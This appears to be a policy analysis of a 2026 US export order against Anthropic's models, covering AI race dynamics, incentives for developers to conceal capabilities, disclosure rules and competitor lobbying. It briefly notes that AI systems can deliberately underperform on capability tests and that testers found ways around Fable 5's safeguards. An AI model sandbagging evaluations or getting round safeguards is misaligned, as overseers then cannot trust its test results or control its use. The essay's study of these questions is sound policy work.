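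In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down does well if its rival also slows down when it catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once earns 0.3448. The difference is small, but it is enough to make the leader race.

In this model, pausing the leader reduces danger while the follower catches up, because the follower is working at capabilities the leader has already reached. The benefit lasts about as long as the lead, unless the follower stops when it catches up. A capability trigger that covers the follower at that point would make it stop, but a restriction on one named firm would not.

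### Did the June order slow the safest developer?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk saw the June order as a step backwards. They hoped that a careful developer would get far enough ahead to pause for safety work at the critical moment, and Anthropic seemed the best candidate. It had kept Mythos Preview off general sale and put classifiers on Fable 5 that annoyed customers. The government then restricted Anthropic's two best models but not its competitors' models, which is the situation in the leader-only row of the table.

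The order also affected Anthropic's research, because its foreign employees lost access to the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories, and conclude that such a ban locks out most engineers. That conclusion is overstated, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Locking out a smaller share would still harm research if it included key people.

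Whether Anthropic is the most cautious developer is open to dispute. David Sacks said that the company refused to fix or withdraw a flawed model, and it put the public version of its strongest hacking model on general sale. Its public position also shifted. Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that Amodei used to argue that American laboratories couldn't slow down because China would not, before he endorsed binding tests in June. According to Fudenberg and Koh, when Amodei called in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Public statements therefore don't distinguish the developers very well.

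In the race model's example, both teams have the same values, but the leader's level of care is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.1. The leader is more careful because its lead allows it to be. On this view, the order would cause harm by taking away the lead, and the harm would be the same if OpenAI had been in front. The argument therefore depends more on the size of Anthropic's lead than on its character.

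If Anthropic led by six months, a complete halt of eighteen days would have used up about a tenth of its lead, and in the model the leader's safety level would fall by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.45. If it led by one month, the halt would have used up more than half of its lead. The British tests suggested a real but fairly narrow lead over OpenAI in hacking, so a one-month lead is hard to rule out.

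But the halt was only partial. American staff could keep using the models for research, foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Anthropic went on selling Opus 4.8 and its other models. OpenAI had its own twelve-day delay at the government's request. Fable 5 also returned with a stronger safeguard, so by the government's account the order made the product safer. The order probably set Anthropic's research back only a little, and the precedent matters more. If a developer expects an order to restrict its best model but not the second-best, it has less reason to build up a lead and use it to proceed more cautiously.

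Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the order mostly hurt defenders, who use such models to find and repair flaws. She cites Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the disputed research and who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. This harm would arise even if the order had no effect on the race between developers.

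### What rivals did in June

Zhipu made GLM-5.2 generally available to its coding subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser list these launches and write that none of this was a coincidence.

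They are probably right about the advertising, but wrong if they mean the models. A laboratory can't train a large model overnight. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese report of 14 June, said that Zhipu had begun testing GLM-5.2 with some subscribers about two days earlier. The testing probably began before the letter arrived, since it was already 13 June in China when the letter came. Zhipu may have brought the general launch forward, but the model was already nearly finished.

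Even the motive for the Saturday launch is uncertain. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) agreed that the timing was odd and looked like marketing. But he thought Zhipu was exploiting a different grievance against Anthropic, which had quietly limited what its model would do for AI researchers.

With Fable 5 gone, customers could get routine programming help from GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, that was nearly as good as what Anthropic still sold. 赵 reported in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8 and 72.6 for GPT-5.5. It was much weaker on the most difficult work, scoring 13 on the harder SWE-Marathon test against 26 for Opus 4.8.

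Zhipu also matched Fable 5 in at least one narrow area, web page design. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* that GLM-5.2 had taken first place from Fable 5 in a ranking. Zhipu's chief executive told Elon Musk that a GLM model would reach the level of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027. The forecast looks optimistic because the chief executive was promoting his company and the larger GLM-5.5 has since been delayed.

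OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have happened before June, so the order can't have caused it. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to large companies with contracts.

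The order did give customers another reason to be wary of long contracts with any one laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reported that companies were already wary because a better model might appear, and could now worry about regulation too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios that customers could not know whether the government would shut off future models, which he called "a big advantage to open models". *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) also described concern about the reliability of American AI.

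Anthropic would have lost some of this business even without the shutdown. Axios reported that paying subscribers were to have Fable 5 for only two weeks before Anthropic began charging extra for it. The offer would have ended around 23 June, in the middle of the shutdown, and Anthropic was probably subsidising subscribers' use during the offer.

The order therefore plausibly changed the timing of a launch, gave rivals a slogan and made some buyers more cautious. There is no good evidence that it measurably shifted usage, and it did not create the Chinese models or the demand for them. Showing a lasting effect would require several months of data comparing customers who had relied on Fable 5 with similar customers who had not.

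### When only one country's firms are bound

A general rule in one country treats domestic rivals alike but does not bind foreign developers. Rostoum argues that Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, are likely to match it within months and are beyond the reach of American export controls. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the combined limits on Anthropic and OpenAI threatened to give Chinese rivals a victory.

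In the race model, a domestic rule works only if foreign developers are far enough behind. Suppose the earlier example also has a foreign team 0.7 behind the leader, and the 0.6 minimum applies only to the two domestic teams. The domestic follower can no longer undercut the leader, so the leader has to worry only about the foreign team and can raise its safety level to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 without the rule. If the foreign team is only 0.4 behind, it overtakes with a safety level just under 0.2, as the unregulated follower did before. The break-even gap is the minimum multiplied by e, here 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

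So a government's question is whether its developers' lead over foreign ones is large compared with what the rule requires. If governments mind losing to each other more than companies do, e is higher, which raises the break-even gap.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When both regard a loss of control as costly enough, both pause. But in a case they call "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on a rough reading of expert surveys, so the finding that this case can occur is more informative than the exact conditions they give for it.

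A follower may take longer to overtake the leader than the size of the lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to pick up and needs 12 months to catch up. On that scale an 18-day interruption is trivial, and a government could impose a pause of some months without losing the lead. A permanent slowdown is riskier. In Gan's example, two kinds of domestic rule reduced the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raised the world's risk, because they slowed the leader most at the end, when a follower that caught up would have a very capable system.

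Fear of foreign rivals can also be exaggerated. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether giving up regulation to win an "AI arms race" would do much for national security, and argues that arms-race thinking has left international agreements with little more than voluntary pledges. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China regulates AI too. Every public-facing generative AI service there must pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Beijing also discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, although these were better than the domestic alternatives.

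This weakens the claim that any American rule is unilateral disarmament, but it doesn't show that the two countries restrain the same things. Much of the Chinese system concerns content, and a model could pass a review of its political statements while being very good at breaking into computers. The effect on the race depends on whether the foreign rule makes a developer spend time on the same dangers.

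A government can also directly influence the gap between the leader and its followers. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. If that is roughly right, general limits on chip exports can offset some of the time the leader loses to a domestic safety rule.

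## Incentives to hide capabilities

The arguments about racing mostly assume that a regulator can tell which developer is ahead. But officials learn much of this from the developers, who decide what to test and publish. A developer that expects officials to act on its results has a reason to withhold or understate what its models can do (*concealment*).

### The ratchet effect

Economists first encountered this problem in centrally planned economies. A factory manager knows much more than the planner about how much the factory can produce. If output beats this year's target, the planner sets a higher one next year. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a good result earns a larger reward now but a harder target later. A sensible manager therefore holds back some output. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and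 the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, observes that planners typically revise the whole reward scheme as they learn from a firm's performance, so the manager has to consider future changes to the scheme as well as next year's target.

Tirole and Laffont (1988) model the problem over two periods in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*. A firm knows its own ability, while the regulator sees only its cost or profit, which also depends on hidden effort. After the first period the regulator sets new terms, and the firm can accept them or quit. In this model, no first-period contract gets every firm to reveal its exact ability. An able firm that reveals itself will face tough terms later, so the regulator has to pay it well at the start. But then a less able firm can pose as able, collect the payment and quit before the tough terms arrive. Firms of different ability end up behaving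 alike, and the regulator learns little.

The difficulty is that the regulator can't promise not to use what it learns. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, he kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. This is only partly reassuring, because an American developer can't take its models to a competing government. But developers compete for customers, and a company that hides its models' best abilities will lose sales.

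### Reading silence

Customers may also draw conclusions from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average. Sellers with better than average goods will then disclose their quality. Buyers conclude that the remaining sellers' goods are worse than they had thought, so the best of those sellers disclose too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

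If an AI developer doesn't disclose what its model can do, customers will infer that the model is weak, while officials who fear cyberattacks should infer that it is dangerous, because a developer with a harmless model would gladly prove it. If this reasoning worked perfectly, a developer would gain nothing by hiding a dangerous capability from the government.

A developer can't prove that a model lacks a capability. It can show that a model can break into a network by having the model do it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Officials also can't be sure that a developer that reports nothing has run the test.

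Disclosure requirements may discourage a firm from learning about its own risks. The law and economics scholars Steven Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky compared voluntary and compulsory disclosure of product risks. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm has reason to test, since a good result helps sales and it can withhold a bad one. If disclosure is compulsory, a bad result hurts the firm, so it may test less, and then nobody learns about the risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has raised a similar worry about AI, that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from looking too closely at their own practices.

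### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains 50 from being open about a new model, through sales, recruitment and its reputation for honesty. A restriction on this developer alone would cost it 1,000, because customers would move to its rivals. A restriction that also covered the rivals would cost it 200, because customers would have fewer alternatives. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

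The developer stays silent if candour raises the chance of restriction by so much that the expected loss exceeds 50.

| Situation | Rise in the chance of restriction | Loss if restricted | Expected loss | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials restrict this developer alone | 10 points | 1,000 | 100 | Silence |
| Officials restrict everyone with such a model | 10 points | 200 | 20 | Candour |
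| Same general rule, triggered by the developer's own tests | 40 points | 200 | 80 | Concealment |

Restrictions that name specific firms encourage developers to keep quiet about their test results, but developers can still test as thoroughly as they like for their own purposes. A general trigger that depends on self-testing encourages weak testing, because a thorough test could itself trigger the restriction. The developer would do better to give its testers little time, or to stop while the score is still comfortably below the threshold.

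The developer tolerates a rise of up to 5 points when it would be restricted alone, and up to 25 points when its rivals would be restricted too. This higher tolerance is the advantage of a general rule, but the leading developer doesn't always benefit from it. If only one model meets the criterion at first, the leader bears close to the full loss of 1,000 until a rival catches up. With a rise of 10 points, candour is no longer worthwhile once the expected loss from restriction passes 500, which happens if the leader expects to be restricted alone for more than three-eighths of the time. For a developer with a very large lead, a general rule therefore has much the same effect as one that names it.

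Laboratories may also hide dangerous capabilities to avoid speeding up their rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival also hears the warning, takes it as a hint that the laboratory has made progress, and may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they warn less often. In Ding's numerical illustration, about 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress, but it still speeds up about 61 percent of the time.

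### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

Some of Anthropic's critics think its own statements brought on the June order. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called chief executive Dario Amodei's arguments "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he was "reaping what he sowed", Digital Today reported. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the argument more carefully, pointing out that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a kind of cyberweapon and asked for regulation. He concluded that the company was responsible for patching any hole in Fable's guardrails, big or small.

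According to Digital Today's summary, the *Financial Times* counted words related to risk, regulation and safety in Anthropic's and OpenAI's official statements, social media posts and articles in 2026, including those of their chief executives. Anthropic used these words about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 times for OpenAI. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, while OpenAI used them 30 and 10 times.

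The count is good evidence that Anthropic talked about danger much more than its main rival did, but poor evidence that this talk caused the order. An essay calling for regulation raises the count without disclosing anything about a particular model, and a company whose model is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities has more reason to talk about danger. The comparison also covers only two companies. OpenAI had been far quieter about risk, yet two weeks after the order officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 as well. This suggests that a model's capabilities mattered more than how its maker talked about risk, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order.

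A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 had damaged trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is the full explanation, the lesson for other developers is to fix flaws when officials ask, rather than to hide capabilities. But Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so rivals have to guess which lesson applies, and their guesses will shape how they behave.

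Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asked why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. Others said on social media that Anthropic had simply got the regulation it wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that supporting some regulation doesn't oblige anyone to support every version of it. He compared the order to burning down the house of someone who had complained of the cold. Anthropic had asked for a fair and transparent process set out in law, so it was not being inconsistent. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the order, partly blamed Anthropic for feeding public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and partly blamed regulators for not seeing past the hype.

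Even if Anthropic invited the order, punishing it for its warnings could be a mistake. Theunissen's opinion piece *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* argues that other laboratories will now "build in private" and publish nothing that officials could use against them. His main example is Anthropic's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, which he thinks made the company easier to scrutinise. The example doesn't fit the facts very well, because the disputed bypass reportedly came from Amazon's testing, not from Anthropic's records. After this episode, a developer might be more inclined to limit what its partners can test, which would be worse for safety than toning down its press releases.

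*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026), a forum post that its author rates as low-confidence, suggests that Anthropic may have suffered for alerting the government to its models' dangers. Nobody outside the government can confirm or rule this out, but the possibility alone might lead a rival's lawyers to advise caution about similar disclosures.

### Disclosure since June

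Before June 2026, developers were fairly open about worrying results. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology. The threat of an export order probably didn't affect their decisions to disclose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote the day after the order that the possibility of one had not been actively shaping AI laboratories' choices.

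The threat has been real since 12 June. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A researcher could therefore compare what developers published before and after 12 June. There doesn't seem to be any such study, and the evidence so far consists of single cases.

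OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol, two weeks after the order, goes against the prediction that developers will keep quiet about capabilities. OpenAI advertised that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of hacking skill. But it had already agreed to a limited release with the government, so officials learned little from the announcement. A developer without such an arrangement might have said less.

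A researcher could use *system cards*, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities, tests and risks, to study whether developers have become more guarded. Counting the cards would not be enough, because California has required a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, and a more guarded developer would probably keep publishing but say less. The researcher would have to compare how many hacking tests each card reports, who ran them, and how long they took.

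A developer can withhold a model from sale without concealing what it can do. In April, Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview, a model that most people couldn't use. The harder case is a model that a company uses internally without telling anyone. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders know too little to judge the risks of models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models.

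A developer that hides such a model loses sales, but it gives up less than it would by hiding a product because it can still use the model to speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. Arel cites a much lower outside estimate of about 1.55 times, which would still be a large benefit for a research company. The June order covered internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees, so keeping a model in-house doesn't legally protect it from such an order, but officials can't restrict a model they don't know about.

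Some rules already cover internal use. California requires large developers to submit risk summaries every quarter, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a developer has to report, so a guarded company could comply while reporting very little.

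In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, in the first assessment of internal risk to cover several companies. Repeating the assessment would be one of the better ways to detect whether a company had become more secretive, since it would then have to refuse or narrow access.

### Volkswagen's test mode

The best-measured case of cheating on a general test is Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. American law limits the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car may emit, and manufacturers had to show in a laboratory that each model complied. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the pattern of speeds. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test but mostly did not on the road.

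In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had expected American diesels to be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models, it admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. The software was in nearly half a million American cars and about 11 million worldwide, and the company agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

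Volkswagen's competitors faced the same limits, so a general rule did not remove the motive to cheat. The rule may even have strengthened that motive, because a company that secretly avoids a cost its rivals pay gains an advantage over them. Manufacturers can also exploit a test without fraud. The same research group estimated that the gap between European cars' official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to 42 percent in 2015, much of it because companies used legal tricks when preparing cars for testing.

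An AI developer could cheat on capability tests with less effort than Volkswagen needed to cheat on emissions tests, and leave less evidence. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that investigators later found, whereas a developer can get a low score just by giving its testers poor tools or too little time. Researchers have also shown that AI systems can deliberately underperform on capability tests.

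A penalty has to be large to deter concealment. In the third row of the worked example, the developer gains 30 by concealing. If regulators catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed 300, or six times the value of candour. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model, though reputational damage may be a stronger deterrent.

### Making candour safer

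Lawmakers can require disclosure before release, so that a developer can't avoid the duty by never selling the model. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, and otherwise every 90 days. At first, the reports would cover the worrying behaviour the developer watches for and how it plans to respond, how much more capable its internal models are than its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the code that trains its models a human expert reviews.

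Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost, although they expect most of it to come from setting up the system. Published reports could also worsen the race. For example, if one developer reveals that it has shifted a lot of computing to internal research, others may feel they have to follow. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor publishing summaries and sending the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

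They concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but think it has little incentive to mislead because its published safety framework leaves a record. That seems too optimistic now, because the June order, which came after their April paper, gave developers a much stronger reason to be careful about what they admit.

Outside testing reduces the incentive to conceal. Suppose that in the third row of the table, outside testers would discover a concealed ability 40 percent of the time, and officials would then treat the developer as if it had been honest. Concealment now avoids only 24 points of risk instead of 40. That is worth 48, slightly less than the 50 that honesty is worth, so the developer is honest. For a developer that would be restricted alone, as in the first row, testers would have to succeed more than half the time. Testers can miss some concealed abilities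 and still deter concealment, but they need to be good and to have access to the internal model.

There are capable outside testers. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then fixed. But this testing teaches outsiders valuable secrets, including how to defeat the safeguards. In most cases, the developer still decides which testers to let in. If it believes that a partner's report led to the June order, it may prefer testers who report only to the company.

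Whistleblower protection works against both kinds of concealment, because an employee may know that a model is stronger than the company admits or that managers cut a test short. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it bars all frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, which leaves out most of the engineers who use an unreleased model every day. Broader coverage would catch more concealment, but it would also produce more mistaken reports and leaks of legitimate secrets.

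A *safe harbour* is a legal promise not to penalise someone for conduct that meets certain conditions, in this case disclosing a dangerous capability. In the worked example, it would have to cut the extra chance of being restricted alone from 10 percentage points to less than 5. The promise can't be absolute, because officials must be able to act if they learn that a model can attack power grids. But it could guarantee a fair procedure. Officials might agree to give a developer time to fix a flaw that it reports itself, and to test rival models for the same ability before restricting only one company. Testing rivals would reduce the possible loss from 1,000 to 200 whenever a rival's model had the same ability.

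Another drawback appears in Ding's model, where anything that rewards laboratories for public warnings, including a safe harbour, produces more warnings but also makes rivals more likely to speed up after each one. In his numerical example, a rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3. A reward of about 1.7 then reduces the risk of an accident the most, and with a reward above 4.2 the warnings do more harm than good.

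In Ding's model, supplementing public warnings with a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem cuts the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning from about 61 percent to 8 percent. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders. The parameters are invented, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size. The result also assumes that the channel doesn't leak.

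American aviation has a long-running system of this kind. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before passing the information on. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though it can still ground an unsafe aircraft. NASA's role matters because it cannot punish anyone, whereas an AI developer that reports to the Commerce Department is reporting to the department that can restrict it.

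Aviation's practice of removing pilots' names from safety reports would be difficult to copy for AI because there are so few developers. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands. If perhaps ten American companies work at the frontier, a report that some model can break into a well-defended network points to one or two of them, no matter who collects the report.

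## Lobbying by competitors

Officials also hear about a developer's models from its competitors, which may profit if the officials act. If the government can restrict a single firm by name, a rival gains by getting a competitor named, because the rival keeps selling its own products and picks up some of the competitor's customers. Under a general trigger, the rival has to obey the same rule, but it can still gain by influencing where the threshold falls and how much compliance costs.

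### Why firms ask for restrictions

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now called *regulatory capture*. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers a dollar and gives each of ten firms $10 million, the firms will hire lobbyists and hardly any customer will notice. Stigler thought an established industry would particularly want rules that keep newcomers out.

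Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might want a rule that costs it money. Suppose compliance costs every firm 100 a year, and a large firm sells 1,000 units while a small one sells 100. The rule adds 0.1 to the large firm's cost per unit and 1 to the small firm's. If the small firm has to raise its price by 1 to stay in business, the large firm can do the same. Assuming no customers stop buying, the large firm then earns an extra 1,000 in revenue and spends 100 on compliance. The small firm doesn't have to go bankrupt for this to work. A restriction on one named firm is even better for its rivals, because their costs don't rise.

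Bruce Yandle, a former regulator, coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to describe how groups with moral and financial motives can favor the same law. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal liquor while the shops were shut. Even if the two groups never met, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them for it.

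The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in 2023, casting people who fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from licensing as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Yandle's story gives officials a reason to check who would profit from a rule, but the rule may still be good, since the people who support it on principle might be right.

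### Getting a competitor named

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, is the clearest case of an entity listing that overlapped with a commercial dispute. In December 2017 Micron, the only large American memory maker, sued Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC for stealing its designs. Jinhua and UMC sued Micron in China, where a court temporarily barred it from selling some products in July 2018. The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List that October, and the Justice Department announced criminal charges three days later. American engineers left Jinhua's new factory, and UMC suspended its work on the project.

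Commerce said it listed Jinhua because it feared that the company's output, probably based on American technology, would threaten the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory chips for military systems. Competition with Micron was therefore part of the security concern. The argument is coherent, but almost any military supplier could make it about a foreign rival.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and agreed to pay $60 million, so Micron's complaint had substance. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case. By then, Commerce had restricted Jinhua for more than five years. The acquittal did not require Commerce to remove it from the list, because the listing committee needs only reasonable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal court's.

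The *Washington Post* reported in October 2012 that American competitors were among those urging officials to scrutinise Huawei, and described a Cisco presentation on Huawei and national security that had circulated since 2011. Cisco had sued Huawei in 2003 for copying its router software. But Commerce did not list Huawei until 2019, and it cited an indictment over sanctions on Iran, so Cisco's part in the decision is hard to establish. In addition, the obvious replacements for Huawei in mobile networks were two European companies, Ericsson and Nokia.

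OpenAI made a more direct request in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It called the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, compared it with Huawei, and suggested that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in such a ban, because DeepSeek had recently released the weights of a model that competed with OpenAI's paid ones. OpenAI also had unusual knowledge of DeepSeek, having said in January that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Texas, Taiwan and Australia had barred DeepSeek from government devices before OpenAI wrote, so its submission can't have caused those bans.

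When a company persuades the government to restrict a specific rival, the rival's other competitors benefit too. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, gained from Jinhua's trouble along with Micron. The company that lobbied also risks becoming the next target, which may deter American AI developers more than it deterred Micron. Herrera and Nolan reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said nothing in public about the June order against Anthropic. About two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its own model.

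### Amazon's warning

Amazon, whose warning preceded the June order, had mixed interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but it also develops competing models and agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other laboratories.

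Other reports make the warning sound less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It does not name them, so they may have been competitors, worried customers or both. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon would not discuss the details but said governments often seek its advice on security risks.

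As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon stood to lose a good deal from an order that endangered Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had also filed paperwork for the listing. If Jassy did warn about every laboratory's models, he was not asking the government to restrict Anthropic alone. But that detail comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had a reason to defend the company because even its own employees were joking that it had "snitched".

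The officials themselves seem to have decided to name only Anthropic. One of them told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. This standard was general but unpublished, and at the time only Anthropic's models met it.

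S&P Global reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, later denied that the order was based on a phone call but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The denial could be true even if Jassy's call started the evaluation. But Lutnick's letter went out about a day after the call, which left little time to examine the bypass.

Officials had other worries that could explain the speed. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

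According to a person close to Anthropic cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026), the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days of the launch, and the companies' warnings are the most likely reason. Amazon probably determined when the government acted, and suspicions built up over the Mythos list probably made officials more willing to act.

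### Exceptions granted one at a time

Once a restriction exists, companies lobby for exceptions to it. The best quantitative evidence on how officials grant them comes from trade policy. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods, which began in 2018. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a particular product. Officials said they would consider whether the tariff would cause serious harm, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was important to China's industrial strategy.

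The researchers matched the applications to the financial and political records of publicly traded companies, which left 7,015 of about 52,700. Officials had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. The researchers measured political ties by lobbying spending and donations from company-sponsored political action committees in the 2016 election cycle. That was two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have donated to win exemptions.

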